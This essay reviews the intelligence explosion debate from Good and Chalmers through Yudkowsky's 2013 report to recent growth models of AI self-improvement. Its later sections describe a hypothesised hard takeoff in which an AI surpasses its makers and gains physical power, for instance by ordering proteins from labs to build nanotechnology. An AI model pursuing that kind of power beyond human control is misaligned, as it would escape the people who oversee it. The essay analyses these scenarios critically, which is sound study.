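# Returns on Cognitive Reinvestment: The Intelligence Explosion Debate After 2013

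## Good's claim and the question posed in 2013

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine builds a successor more capable than itself, the successor does the same, and machine intelligence ends up far beyond human intelligence. The idea dates from the 1960s. People who take it seriously still disagree about whether the process would start, how fast it would run, and whether a single project or the whole world economy would carry it. In 2013 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment. He asked whether a mind that works on improving minds gains enough ability to make a larger improvement the next time.

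In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations often omit.

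If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better machine than people could. Since people designed the first machine, the new one would be better than the first, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. If this reasoning holds, the result is a series of machines, each better than the last. But it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be. If the improvements keep shrinking, the total improvement can stay small even if the series never ends.

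*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had already proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater cost, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. The last machine would be taught its own construction and asked for a larger and more economical design. Good guessed 1978 for the date. He also used the word "unquestionably" there, to predict an explosive development in science, by which he meant progress far faster than any science had yet seen. A page later he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that people might have to settle for machines that were merely superb at retrieving information. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become "mentally unbalanced", as firms and countries can grow too large. He thought it "odds on"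 that no ceiling existed, which is a much weaker claim than "unquestionably".

### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. He used AI to mean artificial intelligence of human level or greater, AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He qualified each claim with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

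Chalmers set out Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++ as an induction. The first AI+ exceeds its creator by some amount δ. If every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough steps will reach AI++. The induction is valid, but its condition rests on an assumption Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can build machines 10% more intelligent than any its maker could build.

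Chalmers saw several ways for the thesis to fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. It may also correlate poorly with design skill, so that a more intelligent machine is no better an engineer. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that series continued forever, the machines would end up only about 21% more intelligent than the starting machine, so there would be no explosion even though each machine was better than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires.

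The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. For any measure on which it succeeds, someone can construct another on which it fails, for instance by taking logarithms. Chalmers answered that only measures close to the intuitive idea of intelligence count. That may be enough for arguing about whether superintelligence will arrive, but it helps less with how fast, because growth that looks steady in one unit can look explosive in another.

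He also showed that the argument needs much less than the full thesis. Proportionality has to hold only for one class of systems that people can build, and for perhaps a hundred steps. The argument also doesn't require a single thing called intelligence, only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and another capacity that people care about and that rises along with it.

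Two years later Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on the paper. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers pointed out that the definition of δ already rules out shrinking steps. He was right, but this does not settle much, because McDermott can argue instead that at some stage no machine will manage another full step. Chalmers conceded that the premise that full steps would continue was open to question. He called the proportionality thesis "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it. He was optimistic because he thought the space of possible computations is vast and evolution is unlikely to have come near its limits. This is a reason to think there is room above human intelligence, but it is little evidence about whether each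 step up is harder than the one before.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave him a parody that illustrates the same difficulty. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better would not obviously produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits how far teachers can improve. Defenders of Good can reply that designing software differs from teaching people in these respects. But then their argument depends on those differences, which are matters of fact about how hard minds are to improve.

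### The 2008 debate and the missing models

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued over those matters of fact before Chalmers named the thesis. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged in late 2008 over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted it. He asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools improve one another in a closed loop until it can burst out and dominate most industries, and offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a real approximation. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and his team went on to build them. In 1968 he gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his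 funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson explained that useful tools take a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI minds should fare any better than Engelbart's. Yudkowsky replied that much depends on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input or changes its own structure. He thought this, together with the way early wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, whose tools left his team's brains unchanged, did not.

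Neither of them had a formal model. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) reviewed the equations proposed for runaway growth in population, technology, cities and whole economies. Sandberg's most solid finding was that even small increasing returns in such a model can produce radical growth. Yet he closed by pointing out a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". He thought building one might be the most important problem in the field and also the hardest, since it seems to require understanding superhuman minds, or at least bounding what they can do.

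Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, which Sandberg included, supposes that machines of near-human ability join the community of computer scientists, and that computing power per dollar doubles faster as this community grows. With one choice of numbers, growth becomes infinite in 4.62 years. But the quantity that grows is the effective size of a research community, and the equations have no term for a mind smarter than its designers. People held firm views despite the lack of models. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes a later post in which Sandberg was struck by how confident workshop participants were about the speed of self-improvement, some sure that it would be fast and others that it would be slow.

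The same gap separates an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, although people often call both a "singularity". Hanson had modelled the speed-up in 1998. In his equations, computers become cheap enough to replace skilled human workers, factories can build new "workers" to meet demand instead of waiting for children to grow up, and the economy doubles in months instead of years. This could happen without any mind smarter than the cleverest person alive, whereas Good's claim is about smarter minds designing smarter minds. Evidence for one does not easily carry over to the other. Sandberg judged that historical data on the rate of technological and social change can probably neither support nor dispute an intelligence explosion.

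### The report of April 2013

Yudkowsky took Sandberg's remark as his starting point. In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation where he worked, published his 93-page technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He announced it as a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to the 2008 debate. He wanted economists, or modellers who knew some economics, to take up the problem. "Microeconomics" in the title refers to the study of agents who seek the best return on what they invest. Yudkowsky thought economics a closer fit than physics because an AI, unlike the uranium in a nuclear pile, would try to get round whatever was slowing it down.

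Yudkowsky posed an open problem, whether a mind can get sustained returns by reinvesting cognitive improvements in further improvement. He gave informal reasons for expecting large returns but did not set out to prove that an explosion will happen. He also wrote that Good's starting point, a machine that far surpasses every human at everything, would be sufficient to set off the process, but that the necessary level is probably far lower. Chalmers had noted that a lower starting point was possible in principle, but added that humans are the only clear case of a system able to start the process.

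Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. Optimization is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue steered games against Garry Kasparov towards positions in which it won. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" separates human engineers from natural selection, which also produces good designs in many domains, but slowly and with far more computation.

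After giving the definition, he told readers that they need not accept it. Someone who asks why fire is hot should not begin by defining fire as the release of phlogiston (the substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things gave off), because that builds a theory into the question. They should instead point at the bright hot stuff coming out of the sticks. Similarly, he was content to describe intelligence as the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that plays chess, prices bonds and works out gravity. He also had a practical reason. His definition measures how narrow a target a mind can hit, which does not correspond directly to much that historians or economists can observe.

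A badly chosen definition can also settle the question by accident. One proposal counts a machine as improving itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce it, rises. For an isolated deterministic machine, one can prove that this length grows no faster than the logarithm of time, which seems to rule out an explosion. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can invent powerful technology without raising its Kolmogorov complexity in isolation. The reply is convincing against that proposal, but his looser description, "smartish stuff", has no unit, and people who disagree about whether returns are large or small first need to agree on what they are measuring.

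Yudkowsky set several large subjects aside, including whether monitoring could prevent an explosion and whether a catastrophe such as global warming might wreck the world economy first. He wanted to avoid the circular argument that an explosion does not matter because monitors will stop it, and that a failure of monitoring does not matter because an explosion is impossible. He also left out machines whose goals make them prefer to grow slowly, reasoning that almost any goal gives a machine some motive to become more capable, and that nobody has a reason to build a deliberately slow AI unless a fast one is possible. He summarised in a few pages what goals an AI would have and how to make them good, but treated this as a separate topic. He saw a high return on cognitive investment as neither good nor bad news, only as a sign that more depends on policy.

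He therefore proposed to study a rational agent trying to improve itself as fast as it can, facing only the obstacles already in the world. These include firewalls on home computers but not a worldwide police force hunting for self-improving machines. The answer for this case is something like a maximum speed, which a real project with cautious owners or a watchful government might never approach.

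### Three ways to invest in a mind

An agent can put cognitive work into minds in three ways. It can acquire more computing hardware to run a larger mind or more minds, obtain faster hardware to speed up the same mind, or find better algorithms to get more thinking out of the chips it already has. Human civilisation has long reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but so far it has had no way to do any of this to the brains of the people who make the discoveries.

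Faster hardware has an advantage over more hardware when work must be done in sequence. A hundred researchers working for one year put in as many hours as one researcher who thinks a hundred times faster, but only the fast one can finish a chain of a hundred steps in that year if each step takes a year of ordinary thought and depends on the one before. Speed can also compound without any gain in cleverness, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion and treats as logically independent of the intelligence explosion. If machine designers double the speed of computers in every two years of their own working time, and then run on the computers they have designed, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and an infinite number of them would fit into four years if physics allowed it. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence, but he grants that a being able to do in one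 second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond us. For Yudkowsky's purposes, faster thought counts as a return just as better thought does.

Yudkowsky set out three positions on the size of the returns, with a scenario for each. In the "intelligence fizzle", each gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, so reinvested gains soon dwindle and even a machine as able as the mathematician John von Neumann changes little. In the "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains at a roughly steady exponential rate, and growth quickens gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", a machine that can enlarge, speed up and redesign itself improves far faster than human societies ever have, at first without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky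 warned that these are points on a spectrum, and that the spectrum combines several possibly independent quantities into one. For instance, someone who expected large returns on better algorithms but poor returns on extra hardware would fit none of the three descriptions exactly.

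## When reinvested gains fade, compound or accelerate

Yudkowsky distinguished his three scenarios by the multiplication factor k, a term from nuclear engineering. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. For minds, it is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement sets off. In the fizzle k is well below 1, in the combustion it is slightly above 1, and in the explosion it is far above 1 and the returns also arrive quickly. He added that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy, but only wanted a simple process to start from.

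### Fermi's pile

On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team gradually pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off because k was still below 1. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing roughly 16,000-fold before the team shut the reaction down.

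The pile's k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,155 generations, and the speed of growth depended on how long a generation lasted. Most neutrons are "prompt", meaning they are released at the moment of fission. About 0.6% are delayed, because they come from the later decay of fission products. Counting prompt neutrons alone, k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could not sustain itself without the delayed neutrons and could grow no faster than they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did.

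An AI that must wait for new chip factories before it benefits from its own discoveries is like Fermi's pile, where the reaction grew slowly because it depended on delayed neutrons. An AI that can rewrite its own code, or move onto existing servers, benefits quickly. Two people can therefore agree about the size of the returns and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about the speed of growth.

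A constant k above 1, however large, gives exponential growth. After n generations the number of neutrons has multiplied by k^n, and if generations are equally long, the doubling time stays constant. Even in a nuclear explosion, where k may be around 2.3, the equation never gives an infinite number of neutrons in finite time. For growth to accelerate, k has to rise or the generations have to get shorter. The word "explosion" covers both a very fast exponential and growth that accelerates, and much of the argument about takeoff does not distinguish between them.

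### Returns that fade

The fizzle scenario assumes that an AI doing an amount of work w on improving itself gains something like log(w). Reinvesting this gain brings the total to log(w + log(w)), and the AI can then reinvest that total, and so on. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the totals are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. The first reinvestment adds about 0.007 and the next about 0.000007, so the total practically stops growing after one round.

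But the thousand units of work go in only once, as if someone studied for a thousand days, became cleverer, and then studied for just seven more. A real AI would presumably keep working.

Suppose instead that the AI works continuously, at a rate equal to its ability, and that its ability is the logarithm of all the work it has done so far. It again starts with 1,000 units of work done, and one period is the time it would take to do another 1,000 at its starting pace. Its ability never stops growing, but the growth slows drastically. It gains its next point of ability (from 6.9 to 7.9) in 1.6 periods, the point after that in 3.8, and the one after that in about 9. It needs about 540 periods to double its starting ability.

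People who expect a fizzle can accept this correction, since 540 periods may be centuries. But their claim then changes from "the gains stop" to "the gains come too slowly to matter". Whether that is true depends on how long a period is and how much difference a point of ability makes.

### Moore's Law with the researchers on the chips

For the opposite case, Yudkowsky used Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles at a roughly fixed interval, which he took as 18 months. He had once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why one of his charts continued the trend unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. If human engineers double computing speed in 18 months, then engineers who are programs should follow the halving series of Chalmers's speed explosion, with doublings that take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on, for a total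 of 36 months.

Let y be the researchers' total thinking time. While they are human, y grows in step with the calendar, and computer speed grows as e^y. Once they run on the computers, y grows at the computers' speed, so y′ = e^y. The solution is y = −log(c − t), where t is calendar time and c is a constant. Computer speed is then 1/(c − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches c. Each hour of thought multiplies computer speed by the same factor throughout, so growth accelerates only because the researchers do more hours of thinking per calendar hour.

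With an 18-month doubling time, this continuous version ends after about 26 months instead of 36, because the researchers benefit from each small speed-up immediately rather than waiting for a full doubling. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this kind of delay decides whether growth can become infinite at a finite date. He calls the time one round of the feedback loop takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability stays finite, however large the gains per round.

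Suppose that no generation of chips can take less than a month. The doublings then take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 months, and after that a month each. Within three years, growth becomes exponential at about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people, continue for a while as a much faster exponential, and then flatten out at some ceiling.

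Yudkowsky concluded only that faster researchers should beat the old trend; he did not offer 36 months as a forecast. He also argued that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could only have made slower-than-exponential progress, which is false. His argument is right for a fixed number of engineers. But the effort that went into chips grew enormously over the period, and growing effort can keep progress exponential even while each doubling gets harder.

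### From recalcitrance to r

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the work that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the amount of work the next unit of improvement requires. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through the cases in which the system does all the work itself, so that optimization power equals intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the growth rate is proportional to the square of intelligence, and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time, as computer speed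 does in the folded-in Moore's Law.

If a team of constant size has a system whose capability always takes the same time to double, one would infer that recalcitrance is falling. Bostrom gave Moore's Law as a possible example, though he noted that more and more resources seemed to have gone into it. His formula is close to a definition, because recalcitrance is whatever makes its two sides equal. It becomes a claim about the world only when someone specifies how recalcitrance changes.

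Economists do specify this, in an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for models of economic growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Leaving out a constant, it is:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) · R^λ

Here S is the level of software, for example the amount of research that AI systems can do on a given stock of chips, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much faster work goes when more researchers join at once, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. When λ is 1, Bostrom's recalcitrance is S^(β − 1), which is constant if β is 1.

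Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, R^λ / S^β. If effort grows steadily, this rate stays constant only if S^β grows as fast as R^λ, so software must double λ/β times each time effort doubles. This ratio is the returns parameter r. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, describe it as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles, where 200 people working for a year count as twice the input of 100 people.

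As long as people supply the effort and it grows exponentially, software eventually grows exponentially too, whatever the value of r. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) makes this the condition for using the equation. A long record of exponential growth therefore can't show whether r is above 1 unless we also know how fast the effort grew, and Yudkowsky's argument about the engineers is missing that growth rate.

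Now let the software do its own research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. The growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ − β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. With λ = 1, and taking the time of the first doubling as the unit:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
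|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 | 164 |
| 1 | the same | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 | 8.3 |

At r = 1.2, an infinite series of doublings takes only about nine times as long as the first doubling. At r = 0.8, software still improves without limit, roughly as the fourth power of time. Ord points out that diminishing returns of this kind can never halt growth by themselves, and that a ceiling needs a separate term in the equation. Epoch AI uses "fizzle" for any r below 1, a much milder outcome than the word described in 2013, when it meant that life continues mostly as before for centuries.

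The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how sharply. In an example from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged, but each doubling would then take 87% as long as the last.

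The model omits experiments, which use computing time that better software may not reduce. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if experiments matter much. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds the computing available for experiments constant in its simulations and makes research labour proportional to the level of software.

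Hardly anyone thinks the series would actually reach infinity. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because progress will meet computational and physical limits. Davidson and colleagues give the example of human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing the population to 6.4 billion around 2000. An equation that goes to infinity fit this growth fairly well for many centuries, but growth has since slowed and the equation no longer applies.

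### What counts as diminishing

Linear gains from exponentially larger investments may or may not count against an intelligence explosion, depending on the unit used to measure performance, as Chalmers's remark about taking logarithms suggested.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in the work spent improving a mind adds one point to its score on an ability scale. Returns on that scale diminish severely. But the same minds could also be measured by how much research they do in a day. If each extra point multiplies research output by ten, output is proportional to the work invested. If each point multiplies it by a hundred, output rises as the square of the work, so returns increase. The same minds can therefore show diminishing returns on one measure and constant or increasing returns on the other.

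How much more research a mind can do when its score rises by a point also determines what happens when it works on improving itself. If each point multiplies research output by less than ten, growth is slower than exponential. At exactly ten it is exponential, and above ten it accelerates towards infinity in finite time. "Linear gains from exponential inputs" is therefore compatible with all three of Yudkowsky's scenarios, and we can't tell which one follows without knowing this multiplier. Chess ratings raise the same difficulty, since a rating is itself a logarithm of playing strength.

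Ord shows that some conclusions survive a change of unit. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does too, so taking logarithms cannot remove a singularity. But a singularity can disappear when the new measure has an upper limit. If a system's average time between mistakes on a test goes to infinity on some date, its success rate only reaches 100%, and the system may still be poor at everything the test left out.

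Davidson and colleagues count software as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as a doubling of running efficiency would. This makes research labour proportional to software by definition, but researchers still have to measure improvements in that unit. Efficiency gains are easy to convert because they allow more copies of the same AI researcher to run. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how to convert capability gains, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If they can't, treating a smarter system as a larger number of ordinary ones underestimates how much research it can do.

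## The case that returns are large

Yudkowsky built much of his case for large returns on the idea that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. If that is true, an AI that makes itself smarter gains something that extra copies of itself could never provide. In the scenario he calls a hard takeoff, an AI makes major gains by doing better computer science than the people who wrote it, using computing power it already has or can rent rather than waiting for new chip factories. It keeps reinvesting the gains until it solves problems far better than people do, then uses this advantage to gain power over the physical world, starting from existing technology. Reaching superintelligence might take months or years, or only days or seconds.

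If an AI could make only minor gains from better computer science, an intelligence explosion would never start. If the gains were major but soon ran out, the AI would end up somewhat smarter than its makers and stay there. If each gain needed a new chip factory, growth could continue, but slowly, like the chain reaction in Fermi's nuclear pile. And if intelligence did not bring physical power, a superintelligence could exist without changing much. The case for large returns therefore rests mainly on the claim that the gains are large and keep coming.

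Yudkowsky expects an AI to rewrite its code before it builds factories, because quick returns compound. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold at the end of the year. He also thinks that only the fastest project matters. Some designs might take centuries to reach superintelligence, but people would keep starting new projects until one grew faster.

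### More minds, faster minds and better minds

An AI could use a given amount of computing power to run more minds, a larger mind, a faster mind or a better-designed mind. Yudkowsky informally ranked a better-designed mind highest, a larger or faster mind next, and more minds lowest.

He puts speed above quantity because a fast processor can do the tasks of several slow ones in turn, whereas extra processors can't shorten a chain of dependent steps. He calls the number of events that can happen one after another "serial causal depth". A conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would be about 10^12 remarks long. A processor from 2013 performs about 10^14 steps in a day, although each step is much simpler than a remark. A neuron fires only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps.

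Intel did not try to produce new chips twice as fast by doubling its number of researchers, though it could, with difficulty, have hired that many. Yudkowsky inferred that its most valuable discoveries could only be made after earlier ones. But he expected less from faster thinking than he had as a teenager, because the serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004 and a human who thinks faster is still not a superintelligence.

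Yudkowsky argued for the value of brain size by analogy with computing. If someone splits a processor into ten parts with slow links between them, the parts together can do no better than the original on any problem and will do much worse on many. So a researcher with four times the brain should achieve more than four ordinary researchers. He admitted to "considerable handwaving" here, and asked whether anyone thought the conclusion was false. The evidence from people is weak. Brain size correlates with measured intelligence at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain some of this.

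Yudkowsky's example for quality is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, so ten chimpanzees have two and a half times as much brain as one person. They still can't do the person's job, because no chimpanzee can grasp algebra or the number thirty-seven, and a group of them can't grasp an idea that none of its members can. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to better algorithms. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so it would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. Hanson thinks that humans gained mainly by accumulating knowledge, and if he is right, the comparison is weaker support for the ranking.

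Yudkowsky cited a 1999 chess game as evidence that extra people can add little. Kasparov played over the internet against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The World played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky counted about 10^18 synapses (connections between neurons) on the losing side and 10^14 on the winning side. He thought AIs would cooperate better because they could copy skills from one another, while the World's members had to persuade one another in words. But most of the voters were not strong players, and Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions during the game. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this weakens the evidence substantially.

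He suspected that science scales just as badly. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He blamed this mostly on bureaucracy and other human failings, which a single AI expanding onto more computers would not necessarily share, though he noted that the sociology of science was not his field. But if progress slowed because discoveries got harder, or because each had to wait for the one before, AIs would face the same limit.

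In his forecasts of economic growth, Hanson assumed that people would copy human-like minds without enlarging, speeding up or redesigning them. Yudkowsky thought this made the forecasts too low. Hanson replied that he could leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible, and that modellers nearly always have to leave out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought these omissions all pushed the result in the same direction. He also conceded that his own model made only vague qualitative predictions.

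Even if an AI gains more from a better design than from running extra copies on the same computing power, that doesn't establish that returns are large. The comparison leaves out how much research each better design takes, and each improvement could require more research than the last one made possible.

### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky expected few AIs to improve slowly and steadily by themselves. He predicted that an AI without outside help would either "bottleneck", as every AI had done by 2013, or "break through" into a fast intelligence explosion. Natural selection acted on the brains of early humans from outside, but a self-improving AI depends on its own ability to find improvements. If it is too weak to find any that make much difference, it stalls, but if it does find some, it gets better at finding more and speeds up.

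Suppose the multiplication factor k equals a system's ability divided by 100, and its programmers make the first one-point improvement. A system that begins at 80 gains less each round and levels off at about 86. A system that begins at 90 also slows down at first, but it passes 100 after about 15 rounds, after which its gains grow each round. It reaches 110 after 30 rounds and passes 1,000 before the fiftieth. An observer would see only slow, steady progress for the first 30 rounds. Yudkowsky accepted that such systems could exist, but thought that there would be few of them and that they would be on their way to a fast explosion.

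This pattern depends on k rising with ability. If improvements get harder to find just as fast as the system gets better at finding them, k stays constant. Whatever its starting level, a system then gains ten points in total and stops if k is 0.9, or grows exponentially if k is 1.1. Yudkowsky doubted that difficulty rises that steeply, mainly because blind natural selection kept improving hominid brains without slowing down.

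The prediction also applies only to systems that nobody is helping. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a more gradual start, summarized for a reading group in *Superintelligence 6*. At first people do most of the work of improving the system, so it need not stall even if it can't yet improve itself. They can buy it far more hardware, and its new abilities attract interest and investment. Later the project reaches a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work itself and the feedback loop begins. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall, and concludes that the takeoff will probably be fast or medium.

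### Room above the human mind

The gains can continue only if there is room above human ability, and Yudkowsky thinks there must be a great deal because human minds are so badly designed for science. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, though by his estimate a brain performs about 10^16 operations a second. People now have to invent algorithms with brains that evolved mostly to model and outwit other people. So he sees no reason for improvement to suddenly become harder just above the human level. He called this an impression from long acquaintance with cognitive psychology, which no single study could establish. He also cited *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a 2012 survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, for the claim that the space of possible mind designs is vast.

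*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that the dispute depends mostly on efficiency, and concludes that a fast explosion is possible but unlikely. Engineers often have to trade one strength for another. A heavier car, for example, is safer but uses more fuel. Similarly, a brain that is very bad at multiplication may still be close to the best design for its size and energy supply. An AI without those limits could surpass it, but might need much more hardware and energy.

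People's poor arithmetic is also weak evidence about their ability in science, since computers have multiplied perfectly for decades and this alone never made them good researchers. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that evolution did not select people for research. That makes them unlikely to be the best possible researchers, but we can't infer from it how much effort it would take to build a better one.

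Yudkowsky also thinks an AI would face much less competition than the size of humanity suggests. Seven billion people, with 10^11 neurons each, 1,000 synapses per neuron and about 100 firings a second, perform roughly 10^26 operations a second. But few of them work on any one problem. If 10,000 people work on a problem for eight hours a day, they average about 3 × 10^19 operations a second, two million times fewer. He lowers this figure further because scientists spend years learning what others already know, share ideas slowly in words, and use only part of their brains on the problem. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as is left after these reductions.

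He did not work out the size of these discounts, and the comparison assumes that the AI thinks about as efficiently as a person. If it needed a million times as many operations for the same thought, most of the advantage would disappear. One could also ask, in Hanson's style of argument, why AIs wouldn't have to spend most of their effort earning a living, as people do. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could do simple paid work with a small part of its computing power. Competition among many AIs would drive the pay down, but he expected one AI to be well ahead of the others, so this part of his argument assumes that a single project takes the lead.

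### From thought to power

Yudkowsky's main example of how thought could lead to power was protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's shape from its sequence. An AI that solved it could email sequences to laboratories, some of which promise delivery within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. He thought molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them, and no such nanotechnology has followed. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he was describing a superintelligence, which would also know what to build. But then the difficulty lies in designing machines that work, and his example doesn't show how long that would take.

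An AI that thinks fast may also have to wait for slow experiments, which could hold it back as delayed neutrons held back the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close overnight, so researchers' time must limit their work more than equipment does. Astronomy and high-energy physics are exceptions, because researchers schedule every minute on the instruments. The overnight closures are good evidence about researchers who think at human speed, but if they thought a thousand times faster, equipment would limit many more fields. Yudkowsky accepted that a fast AI might have to wait, but thought that it would work hard to get faster instruments and that the total delay might look short to outside observers.

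### Where an explosion could start

Yudkowsky tried to set limits on how much less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine a system could be and still start an intelligence explosion. His lower limit is an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, because running one repeatedly on itself does not start an explosion.

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by trying perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. Human engineers are far more intelligent, but by 2013 they had been trying to build AI for only about sixty years. An AI might be less clever than a computer scientist but try many more designs, and it might need far fewer attempts than natural selection because it is cleverer. It could also use each improvement to search for the next, whereas natural selection never used the brain of *Homo erectus* to choose later mutations.

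Yudkowsky thinks each new combination of intelligence and search that a project tries has some chance of starting an intelligence explosion. He estimated this chance with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n attempts a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next. After 20 failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is only 1 in 22, but the chance of at least one success in the next 20 is 20 in 41, or nearly half. The rule assumes complete ignorance about how likely success is, so the result is weak evidence that an explosion can happen.

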